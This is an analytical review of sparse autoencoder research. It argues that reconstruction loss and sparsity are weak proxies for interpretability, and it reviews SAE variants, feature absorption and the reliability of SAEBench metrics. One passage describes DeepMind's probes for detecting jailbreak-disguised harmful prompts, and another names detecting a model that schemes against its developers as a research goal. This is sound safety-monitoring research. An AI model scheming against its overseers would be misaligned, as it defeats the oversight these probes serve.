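Several surveys have counted interpretability papers, though mostly not to compare new methods with findings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, found research effort concentrated on developing new methods. Its other categories were reviews, notions of what an explanation is, and evaluations of methods, so it had no category for papers that used an existing method to discover something about a model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) analysed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, which shows that such papers were plentiful but not what share of the literature they made up. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) sorted 2,009 papers on language by the kind of interpretability method involved, including papers that only used or discussed a method.

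In a more recent survey, *Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research should put foundations before ad-hoc methods, used a language model to classify papers conference by conference. The classification covered, among other things, whether a paper claims a novel method as its main contribution or mainly analyses existing methods. This is close to the distinction between methods and findings, but an analysis of a method is not the same as a finding made with it, so work like the Sonnet 4.5 audit would be hard to place.

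Readers seem to value more than methods. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) surveyed people about which interpretability and analysis papers had influenced their work. Nearly a quarter of the papers they named proposed new interpretability methods, while over a third analyzed representations. Outside interpretability, the most-cited papers tend to be cited for their methods, so interpretability researchers may care less about methods than other language researchers do. However, the survey dates from 2024, and influential papers are a poor guide to ordinary ones.

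Even a perfect count of published papers would not show whether interpretability venues favour methods over findings. If 70 percent of accepted papers offered new methods, reviewers might prefer methods, or 70 percent of submissions might have been method papers. Telling these apart would require comparing the acceptance rates of method papers and findings papers of similar quality. None of these surveys makes that comparison, so the claim that venues favour methods rests on testimony and indirect evidence.

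ICLR publishes its reviews and decisions, including those for rejected papers, so the data exist for a proper test of whether reviewers prefer new methods. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of 28,358 submissions from 2017 to 2025 to study influences on acceptance other than novelty, and finds several. Among papers with an average score between 5 and 6, the conference accepted 32.7 percent overall but only 18.8 percent of those whose reviews were mainly negative in tone. Weak and borderline papers did better when their authors replied to reviewers quickly and at length. These are correlations, and a better paper may be easier to defend. But a test for a preference for methods would have to control for review tone and author replies, as well as for quality.

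### Orgad and colleagues on incentives

Orgad and colleagues make the most explicit criticism of the venues. They object that a method can be accepted for novelty alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering" even when it could have more impact. An author who adds an application to a method paper therefore does extra work that reviewers may not credit.

They cite no data for this, but the paper has twelve authors from a range of institutions, and similar complaints about applications are not new. *ICML Posters and Scope*, an undated blog post about what belongs at ICML, calls new algorithms "plausibly the most common category of paper" there. It also lists the ways an application paper can fail, including that reviewers find the solution too straightforward. The author would be lenient about that, because framing a problem so that its solution is easy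 can take a lot of work. The same defence would apply to the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

Orgad and colleagues also think that interpretability lacks clear signals of success. Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method has to improve on established benchmarks, which have moved from toy problems to realistic ones. Interpretability researchers have no agreed equivalent. This may be why reviewers fall back on novelty, since they can judge whether an idea looks new without knowing whether it works. However, better benchmarks might not help people who make discoveries about models such as Gemini or Qwen, because benchmarks rank methods rather than findings.

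Their one figure about reviewing comes from a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, where 21.8 percent of submissions were explicitly flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Researchers submitting to this workshop had good reason to stress how people could act on their results, so the figure suggests that many find it hard to connect their work to a decision.

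The figure may overstate how common this fault is, though, because the workshop's reviewers were looking for it and may have flagged papers that others would have passed. A paper also counted if only one reviewer was dissatisfied. The figure may also understate the fault, since a reviewer who did not raise it may have had worse problems to report. Most importantly, the figure doesn't bear on the choice between methods and findings. A careful discovery about how a model stores facts, with no recommended action, would have deserved the flag as much as an SAE variant with no practical use. The figure also doesn't show what mainstream conferences reward, because these reviewers were applying a standard that those conferences don't impose.

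### Selection without bad intent

The field could drift towards methods even if no reviewer preferred them. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated a population of laboratories that put different amounts of effort into each study. Those that put in less effort produced more results, but also more false ones. New laboratories were more likely to copy the practices of laboratories that published more. Over many generations, effort fell and false discoveries increased, although no laboratory cheated or set out to lower its standards. Adding replication studies slowed the decline but did not stop it.

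Their model is about careless research, and a new SAE variant can be careful work, but the same process could act on the choice of topic. Suppose half the supervisors in a field build variants and the other half look for findings, and reviewers accept 30 percent of submissions of either kind. A variant builder finishes two papers a year. A finding seeker finishes one project a year, and half of those projects turn up nothing worth submitting. On average, the variant builder then publishes 0.6 papers a year, four times the finding seeker's 0.15.

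Now suppose new supervisors come from the two groups in proportion to their publications and keep the habits they learned as students. If *p* is the share of variant builders in one generation, the share in the next is 4*p* / (4*p* + 1 − *p*). Starting from 50 percent, the share rises to 80 percent and then to 94 percent. The reviewers in this example are entirely impartial. The share grows because variants are quicker to make and less likely to fail.

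The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Variants are plausibly the safer project. A student can take an existing SAE, change the activation function, train it and compare the scores, and will nearly always have something to report. A search for an unknown mechanism may take a year and end with a null result, which NeurIPS would publish only if it were surprising. But a successful search may earn more citations, or a better job, than several variants, and that would shift the ratio back toward findings. Employers can also choose people for other reasons.

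Machine learning had related troubles before SAEs. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt complained of papers that credited a new architecture for gains that came from tuning its settings, or that proposed several changes at once without testing which of them had helped. They suggested that strong results had made people tolerant of weak arguments, that the field had grown faster than its supply of experienced reviewers, and that incentives were misaligned. They argued from examples, so their essay can't show how common these practices were. It does make it unlikely that the problem began with interpretability, and Orgad and colleagues say the same of the problem they diagnose.

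### Other reasons to build methods

Researchers may like elaborate techniques, a bias the DeepMind team admitted to having. This taste would also affect what gets published, because most people who review interpretability papers also write them. If they like elegant methods, they will tend to both build and reward them. Changing the reviewer guidelines, which are already sound, would do little about that.

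Limited access to the best models is a less convincing explanation. It explains the shortage of findings about frontier systems much better than the shortage overall. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep to themselves, so Orgad and colleagues count this among the barriers to practical use. No outside academic could have carried out the Sonnet 4.5 audit. But outsiders can study open models freely, and researchers arguing over whether neurons are readable have used Qwen, Gemma and Llama.

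Lack of access to frontier systems might indirectly lead researchers to prefer methods. If techniques carry over to those systems better than facts about weaker open models do, a researcher without access might choose methods for a good scientific reason, without considering reviewers.

The explanation most favourable to the field is that its tools are not yet good enough, as Sharkey and colleagues believe and the AxBench results suggest. If existing tools fail at ordinary tasks, it makes sense for many people to work on new ones. This would explain a high number of method papers without any fault in the venues. It explains less well a long run of small changes to one tool, unless each change fixes a problem that had stopped people from using it. In that case, we would expect other researchers to adopt the improved versions.

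## Reconstruction loss and sparsity as measures of progress

Many small changes to SAEs are easy to justify if each one fixed a problem users had. Most of the papers that introduced these changes instead relied on lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity as evidence. The value of this evidence depends on what the two metrics measure.

### Training an SAE

An SAE turns an activation *x* into a much longer list *f* of latent strengths, and then turns *f* into a reconstruction *r*. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

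encoder: *f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *a*)

decoder: *r* = *Df* + *b*

*E* and *D* are tables of numbers that the SAE learns, and *a* and *b* are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent can be completely off. Each column of *D* is the direction of one latent.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *r*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

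The training loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two terms. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives a sparser SAE with a larger reconstruction error.

Researchers train SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths (the L1 penalty) but report the number of active latents (L0). An SAE with an L0 of 40 has an average of 40 active latents per token. Researchers would rather penalise this number directly, but it changes in whole steps, and the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every latent's direction would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so designers usually fix the length of each direction at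 one.

### Loss recovered

Squared distance treats all errors of the same size alike, but a language model may depend heavily on some directions in its activations and hardly at all on others. Researchers therefore also run the language model with *r* in place of *x* and measure how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. They usually compare the damage with what happens when they replace the activation with zeros:

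loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose a model's loss is normally 3.0 and rises to 10.0 when the activation is zeroed. The loss is 3.20 with SAE A in place and 3.15 with SAE B. SAE A therefore recovers 97.1 percent of the 7.0 difference (1 − 0.20/7.0), and SAE B recovers 97.9 percent (1 − 0.15/7.0).

B's gain means that its reconstructions preserve slightly more of what the model uses to predict text. It doesn't show whether the extra information is about, for example, commas or deception, whether anyone can understand B's latents, or whether the model computes with them. Copying *x* unchanged would score 100 percent without explaining anything. A reader could use these scores to choose between A and B, but wouldn't learn anything new about the model from them.

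The scores also look better than they are because the baseline is zeroing the activation, which does a lot of damage. A loss of 3.0 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 10.0, that number is about 22,000, and almost any reconstruction will do better.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2 percent. But with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The researchers consider this comparison more natural than the percentage.

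### The trade-off curve

Letting more latents be active reduces the error, so neither error nor L0 alone is enough to judge a design. To compare designs, researchers train several SAEs at different levels of sparsity and plot a curve of error against L0 for each design. If a new design has less error at every L0, they can claim a Pareto improvement, meaning that users gain on one measure without losing on the other.

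Reconstruction loss at a given sparsity is a fair test of how efficiently a design compresses activations. It tests interpretability only if better compression brings the latents closer to the features the model uses. Gao and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in the extreme case. An infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation, which would give it an L0 of 1 and no error, but it would just be a list of activations. They write that the goal is to find features useful for applications, not to improve the tradeoff between reconstruction loss and sparsity.

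### Four variants that moved the curve

The L1 penalty makes latents activate too weakly, a fault called shrinkage. Suppose the correct reconstruction of an activation uses one latent at a strength of 1, and λ is also 1. That strength gives no reconstruction error but a penalty of 1. A strength of 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.5, for a total of 0.75. This is the lowest possible total, so the trained SAE represents the concept at half its true strength.

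Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced the Gated SAE in April 2024 to fix this. One part of its encoder decides which latents are active, another estimates how strong they are, and the penalty applies only to the first decision. In three language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary ones for similar fidelity. The ordinary SAEs in this comparison had 50 percent more latents, to make up for the extra computation that Gated SAEs need in training. Correcting the strengths in an ordinary SAE produced only a small part of the gain, so the Gated SAEs had apparently learned better directions too.

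"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" describes its metrics as imperfect proxies and also reports a study in which people rated the interpretability of 342 latents without knowing which kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE) each came from. Gated latents scored an average of 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The paper reports no finding about any of the three language models it used. But shrinkage, in which an SAE underestimates how strongly its latents activate, was a real fault because it misleads anyone who uses those strengths as measurements.

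Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty two months later. Their TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest strengths for each token and sets the others to zero. This lets researchers choose L0 directly and avoids shrinking the strengths that remain. They also reduced the number of dead latents, which stop activating during training and waste computation. Up to 90 percent of latents died without any remedy, but with their remedies only 7 percent died in the 16-million-latent SAE.

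Gao and colleagues didn't regard the curve as the goal, so they added other tests. They checked whether single latents could do 61 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment, and whether simple explanations could predict when a latent would fire. They also measured how narrow the effects were when they switched a latent off. Larger SAEs generally did better. These are mostly facts about SAEs. The closest result to a finding about the language models is that bigger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error. This may mean that bigger models represent more concepts, but reconstruction error can't establish that.

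*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) addresses latents that activate weakly when their concept is absent. Lowering the encoder's offset would remove these false activations, but it would also make the genuine ones too weak. The paper's JumpReLU SAE instead gives each latent a threshold, setting activations below it to zero and leaving those above it unchanged. Training penalises L0 itself, using an estimate of how the average loss changes as a threshold moves.

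On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and better than Gated SAEs. Five people rated 405 latents and found the three kinds of SAE similarly interpretable. Under 0.06 percent of JumpReLU latents fired on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. The paper contains no finding about Gemma. It calls the method a "mild improvement" and says that nobody knows how well its interpretability measures track what makes an SAE useful.

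TopK uses exactly *k* latents on every token, although some tokens probably need more than others. Its inventors had noticed this fault, which led to the next variant. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole batch instead of to each token. With 4,096 tokens in a batch and a *k* of 32, the SAE keeps the 131,072 largest strengths in the batch, whichever tokens they occur on. Some tokens then use a single latent and others more than 80.

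Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in both models they tried, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, BatchTopK always had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest setting. They did not assess interpretability directly, but expected it to be about the same as TopK's because the designs were so similar. Their one observation about the models was that the marker at the start of each text needs very few latents, which is not surprising. Their paper was a short one for a workshop, where a narrow result is reasonable.

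Each of the four variants addressed a recognisable fault in the tool, but none of the papers uses its new SAE to show something about a model that an older SAE had missed.

### Absorption

Improving an SAE's score can also make it a less accurate description of the model. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as perpendicular unit vectors *p* and *c*. When the input is "lion", the model's activation is *p* + *c*.

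A faithful dictionary has one latent for *p* and one for *c*. On "lion", both are active with strength 1, so L0 is 2, the summed strength is 2, and the reconstruction is perfect. Another dictionary keeps the latent for *p* but replaces the *c* latent with one that points along *p* + *c*. Scaled to length 1, the new latent reconstructs the activation by itself with strength √2, so L0 falls to 1, the summed strength falls to about 1.41, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

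The second dictionary therefore scores better on sparsity and no worse on error. It also does no worse on other words, because "lion" always starts with L, so *c* never occurs without *p*. If 10 in every 100 L-words are "lion" and the rest use only *p*, the average L0 on L-words falls from 1.1 to 1.0.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model represents the first letter of "lion". The researcher trusts the latent for words starting with L because it fires on "lemon" and "ladder". It does not fire on "lion", so the researcher wrongly concludes that the model does not represent the first letter there, even though *p* is present in the activation at full strength. The same check would have given the right answer in the first dictionary.

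Chanin and colleagues described this effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and called it feature absorption. The lion latent's direction still contains some of *p*, so the information isn't lost, but a researcher would have to suspect the problem and look for it there. To test for absorption without relying on the SAE, researchers usually train a simple classifier on the original activations to recognise each first letter, then look for words on which the classifier succeeds but the letter's latent stays off.

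Absorption also happens in trained models. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) studied a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a new latent fired on that name instead. Someone examining the larger SAE could easily miss that the model treats Lily as a girl's name. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, so here the score improved while the latent became less useful.

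### A variant with a worse score

The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues designed to reduce absorption, consists of nested dictionaries of increasing size. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Training minimises the total error of all these reconstructions.

In the lion example, suppose the smallest dictionary has room for the L latent but not for a lion latent. If the L latent fires on "lion", the squared error is 1, because only *c* is missing. If it stays off, the error is 2. So the L latent learns to fire on "lion", and a lion latent in a larger dictionary only has to add *c*.

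At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70 percent of the variation in Gemma's activations, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK. But its absorption rate was much lower, at 0.05 compared with 0.49. It used one latent on average to capture a first letter, while BatchTopK used three. It was also better at removing one concept while leaving others alone, though it took about 50 percent longer to train.

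This paper, too, is about SAEs and not about Gemma. But it starts from absorption, a known way in which SAEs mislead people, explains why it happens, and shows that a modified SAE reduces it in exchange for a worse reconstruction score. That is a good reason to publish a variant even without a finding. The paper also depended on earlier work that had diagnosed absorption and found a way to measure it, because the new SAE would have looked like a step backwards on the trade-off curve alone.

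*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested design of Matryoshka SAEs does not guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in every training run.

### What DeepMind learned from using SAEs

Nanda co-authored the papers that introduced the Gated, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and his team produced the first two. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers said their two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In his talk on the team's change of direction, Nanda recalls that they had "some pretty mediocre metrics" but at least had a number they could try to improve. He doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024. The team found that SAEs still worked on much larger models, and it reduced their error, but it did not know how low the error had to be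 or what lowering it would make possible.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tried using SAEs for a practical task, and published the results in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, even when a jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards) disguised them. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, but it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team expected that a probe restricted to a few SAE latents would be less prone to this and would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

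The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals. The ordinary linear probe scored 0.999, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the test prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

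In another test, they trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The score fell by only 0.0018 on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it fell by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts, and still by 0.039 after they trained the SAE further on chat data. The SAE had discarded information about harmful intent, which barely affected the score until the prompts changed. The average reconstruction error over ordinary text would not have revealed this.

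SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. A latent for question marks separated the two sets of training prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which probably improved the ordinary probe as well. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs were similarly good at exposing such problems. Newer SAEs have improved reconstruction loss, but a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, suggests that it may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

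In an exchange about the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the probing experiment does not test the quality of an SAE. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiment instead tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Nanda replied that the result was only one of several reasons he had changed his mind, along with absorption and failures on other tasks. He would have accepted an SAE probe that performed nearly as well as an ordinary one, but he thought a large gap meant the SAE had not found the right concept.

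Marks's objection is good, and Smith and colleagues partly concede it, saying they are now less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe here. "Harmful intent" may not be a single concept in the model. But the objection does not explain the result of the test on reconstructions, where the probe could use any direction and still did worse.

Smith and colleagues concluded that researchers should spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between reconstruction loss and sparsity. They still wanted work that explains a known fault in SAEs and checks that a change has fixed it, and they gave Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. They also warned that interpretability scores can mislead. For example, if nearly all of an SAE's latents detected particular pairs of words and a few uninterpretable latents did all the reconstruction, the average latent would be easy to explain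 but the SAE would be useless. They recommended giving more weight to latents that fire often.

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had a more general objection to using reconstruction as a proxy. It thinks a proxy is good if success on it would persuade researchers that they were closer to a real goal, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming against its developers. Perfect reconstruction would be wonderful, but the team considers it highly unrealistic. It does not see how reducing the unexplained share of the activations from, say, 30 to 28 percent brings researchers closer to any such goal.

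The probing results make this criticism stronger than it would be with the team's testimony alone. The period was not wasted if better SAEs were necessary for later discoveries, but nobody has shown that those discoveries needed the lower reconstruction error.

### Similar errors, different dictionaries

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. If SAEs find a model's own features, two runs with different seeds should find roughly the same ones. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a common way to check this. Researchers take each latent in one SAE, find the latent in the other with the most similar direction, and count the pair as a match if their similarity is above 0.7, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0.

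Even random directions are somewhat similar by chance, so the raw score needs a baseline. In 2026, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compared the agreement between runs with that between random dictionaries. With limited computing power, the reconstruction error could seem to have levelled off while the similarity of the directions was still within 1.5 percent of the random level. A researcher who tracked only the error would have stopped training there and started naming latents that another run would hardly reproduce.

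Longer training brought the directions into closer agreement, but agreement on when the latents fire and what they do lagged behind. The result shows that SAEs can have similar reconstruction error across seeds and still learn different dictionaries. These SAEs were trained with limited computing power, so the result does not show that every published SAE is this arbitrary. If a researcher claims that a model has a certain concept because an SAE has a latent for it, training the SAE again with a new seed is an obvious way to check.

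Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report less worrying results. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run, across several models and SAE variants. The latents that reappeared accounted for most of the reconstruction and predictive performance. The others had little effect individually, and most of them responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

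Gerasimov and colleagues found that even these unstable latents often reflected a small group of dimensions that every run recovered but divided up differently. A claim about the whole group could therefore hold across seeds even when a claim about a single latent would not. Reconstruction error cannot help a researcher tell these cases apart, because different ways of dividing the group can give the same error.

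### The case for keeping the measures

A team that trains dozens of SAEs needs a measure it can check every hour, and reconstruction error and L0 take almost no compute. Human ratings take a lot of work and are often inconclusive. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used a dozen rating assignments and hundreds of latents, and still could not tell whether there was a difference.

The measures are also consistent. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that four reconstruction measures ranked four SAE variants in the same order for every seed, while several measures of how well latents detect known concepts gave no dependable order. Reconstruction measures are consistent partly because they don't track which latents a run learns, so two runs can learn different latents and get almost the same error.

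This may not matter for engineering. A sudden rise in error can reveal a failed training run, and the scaling laws that Gao and colleagues fitted let a team estimate a large SAE's error before training it. *Llama Scope* (2024), a project that extracted millions of latents from Llama-3.1-8B, chose the TopK design partly for its better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. Someone tracing how a model reached an answer also has less to read when fewer latents are active, provided each latent is just as easy to understand.

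Large reconstruction errors matter for findings. If GPT-4 with an SAE in place performs like a model trained with a tenth of the compute, the SAE may be missing much of what makes GPT-4 better than weaker models. A researcher studying GPT-4's most advanced abilities therefore has good reason to want a lower error. There is less reason to want a gain from 97.1 to 97.9 percent, unless someone can show that the recovered part contains something worth knowing.

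Researchers still report these measures prominently. *Aligned Training* (2026), which aims to improve the quality and stability of latents, reports a better trade-off curve across two models, three dictionary sizes and four levels of sparsity. Such results help in deciding how to train an SAE, but an engineer who chose between BatchTopK and Matryoshka on reconstruction alone would have gained two percentage points of explained variation and ended up with nearly ten times as much absorption.

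## Benchmarks and leaderboards for interpretability methods

Researchers who distrust reconstruction error need another way to compare SAEs, and the usual proposal is a benchmark, a fixed set of tests that everyone runs. Much of machine learning uses benchmarks. For example, researchers compare a new image classifier with earlier ones by how many photographs labelled by people it gets right, however clever its design. Interpretability researchers can't copy this directly because nobody has a list of a language model's real features to check an SAE against, so they have to choose other results that a good SAE should produce.

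### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) announced a beta version of *SAEBench*, now the standard suite of tests for SAEs, with a list of nine recent variants and the question of how well any of them worked. In the paper on the full version, also called *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of SAE, including the Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. They trained more than 200 SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and used eight metrics:

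| Metric | Test |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Run the language model on the SAE's reconstructions and see how much worse it predicts text |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then predict from the description when the latent fires |
| Sparse probing | Try to recognise a known concept, such as sentiment, from one or a few latents |
| Feature absorption | Look for words on which a first-letter latent stays off because another latent has taken over its job |
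| RAVEL | Edit latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents so that the model fails questions on dangerous biology but not on other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Switch off latents to rid a classifier of an unwanted association |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switch off the latents for one category and check that classifiers for other categories still work |

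Karvonen and colleagues devised SCR and TPP themselves. For SCR, they train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it partly learns to tell men from women. They then switch off the latents most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set of people. If its accuracy rises from 60 to 75 percent, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 90 percent, switching off the latents has closed half the gap and the SCR score is 0.5. For TPP, if switching off the latents for "nurse" lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 12 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by an average of 3 points, the score is the difference, 0.09.

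Anyone can look up the results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, and rank the SAEs by whichever metric they care about. Karvonen and colleagues did not provide an overall ranking because any weights used to combine the metrics into one score would be arbitrary.

Matryoshka SAEs, which give up some reconstruction accuracy to reduce absorption, did worse than TopK and BatchTopK on reconstruction at a given sparsity. But at commonly used sparsity levels, they were best or nearly best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Variants designed mainly to improve reconstruction were often hard to tell apart on the other metrics. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that gains on proxy metrics do not reliably translate into better practical performance.

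Calling these tests "practical" is generous. Unlearning is the closest to a practical use, and there the ReLU SAE, the oldest design, did about as well as the newer ones. Only one of the available unlearning test sets was usable, because Gemma's knowledge of the material in the others was too limited. Matryoshka's success on absorption is unsurprising, and its advantage on SCR did not appear on the smaller Pythia model. The results are better evidence that the proxies are inconsistent with each other than that Matryoshka SAEs are more useful.

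The benchmark's developers also reversed one of their early findings. In the beta results, ReLU SAEs had relatively little absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. The developers believe the first batch scored well because so many of its latents were dead.

### Chanin's audit

David Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, audited its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). The audit covers only the metrics meant to measure an SAE's general quality, so it leaves out absorption, which diagnoses a particular fault, and unlearning. It adds sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five.

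Chanin first scored one trained SAE five times, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the scores was noise. On sae-probes with five latents, the mean was 0.800 and the standard deviation 0.002. On TPP with 50 latents ("top-50"), the mean was 0.094 and the standard deviation 0.021. By Chanin's calculation, two SAEs scored once each on this version of TPP would have to differ by 0.083, nearly as much as the mean score itself, before a researcher could be 95 percent confident that the gap was real.

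A metric can give repeatable scores without measuring SAE quality. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made by combining 16,384 invented features. Because the true features were known, Chanin could measure how closely each SAE's latents matched them and check whether the metrics agreed. Sparse probing mostly did. TPP was essentially unrelated to quality at its usual setting of 10 latents. With 500 latents, SCR had a rank correlation of −0.64 with quality, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Even with 10 latents, a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

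Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly while they trained on Gemma 2 2B. Training should make an SAE better, or at least no worse, but with 500 latents both SCR and TPP fell as training went on. A researcher who relied on those scores would prefer an untrained SAE to a trained one. Even with 10 latents, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs. Chanin concluded that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. Both metrics were new in SAEBench, and they accounted for two of Matryoshka's five good results.

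Researchers who propose new variants usually compare similar SAEs, so Chanin tested four variants of Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested dictionaries sampled at each training step, and trained each one with three different seeds. Running the metrics at various settings gave 34 scores for each SAE. For each score, Chanin calculated how much of the variation came from the choice of variant and how much from the training seed or when the SAE was scored.

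The variant accounted for more than 20 percent of the variation in only seven of the 34. Pure noise would reach that level less than once in a thousand times. Chanin classifies four of the seven as reconstruction metrics: squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity and the share of latents that are not dead. The other three were two versions of sae-probes and one part of RAVEL.

The four metrics are not fully independent. Explained variance is one minus the squared error divided by the total variance, so the two measures must rank SAEs identically on the same activations. The share of live latents doesn't measure reconstruction. On sae-probes with five latents, one variant also scored best for every training seed, but it was not the variant that scored best on these four metrics.

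### Why reconstruction error survives

Reconstruction error has little noise because it averages over a very large number of tokens and does not need labelled concepts, a newly trained classifier or a language model as judge, each of which adds noise. A small improvement to an SAE can therefore produce a clear gain in reconstruction but overlapping error bars on most of the metrics that come closer to what people want to know. Readers and reviewers find the clear result more convincing, so authors can make it the centre of a paper without acting in bad faith. This helps explain why reconstruction error is still used despite so much criticism, some of it from people who relied on it.

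However, Chanin does not know whether the four Matryoshka variants in the audit differ in quality. If they are equally good, a metric that can't distinguish them is working properly, and the consistent ranking by reconstruction error reflects a difference that doesn't matter. The comparison also uses only one language model, fairly short training and three seeds, the minimum for such an analysis.

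Even the most reliable metric misses some failures. In another check, Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder, so that every latent still fired at the right times but pointed in the wrong direction. The shuffled SAE scored 0.881 on sae-probes, the same as the intact one, and its automated interpretability score did not change either, because both tests measure only when latents fire. Its scores on RAVEL, SCR and TPP collapsed. A researcher who followed Chanin's advice to drop SCR and TPP would therefore still need RAVEL, or something like it, to catch this kind of failure.

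### Winning by luck

Noise does more harm when a researcher tries several variants and reports the best. Suppose that four variants are in fact equally good, and that the researcher scores each of them once on TPP top-50. Take the mean of 0.094 and the standard deviation of 0.021 from Chanin's repeated runs, and assume that the noise is normally distributed. The largest of four draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean:

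expected lead = 1.03 × 0.021 ≈ 0.022

0.022 / 0.094 ≈ 23 percent

The winner will therefore appear 23 percent better than it is, on average. If one of the four is the standard SAE and the other three are new, a new one will come first three times out of four, even though none of them improves on the standard SAE.

A lead of 0.022 is far below Chanin's threshold of 0.083, but readers who saw only the four scores would not know the metric was noisy enough to ignore it. Averaging five scoring runs per variant would cut the expected lead to about 10 percent. On sae-probes with five latents, the lead from luck would be about a quarter of one percent even with single runs. These figures cover only the noise in scoring a finished SAE, and retraining the variants with new seeds would add more.

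### AxBench and the simple baselines

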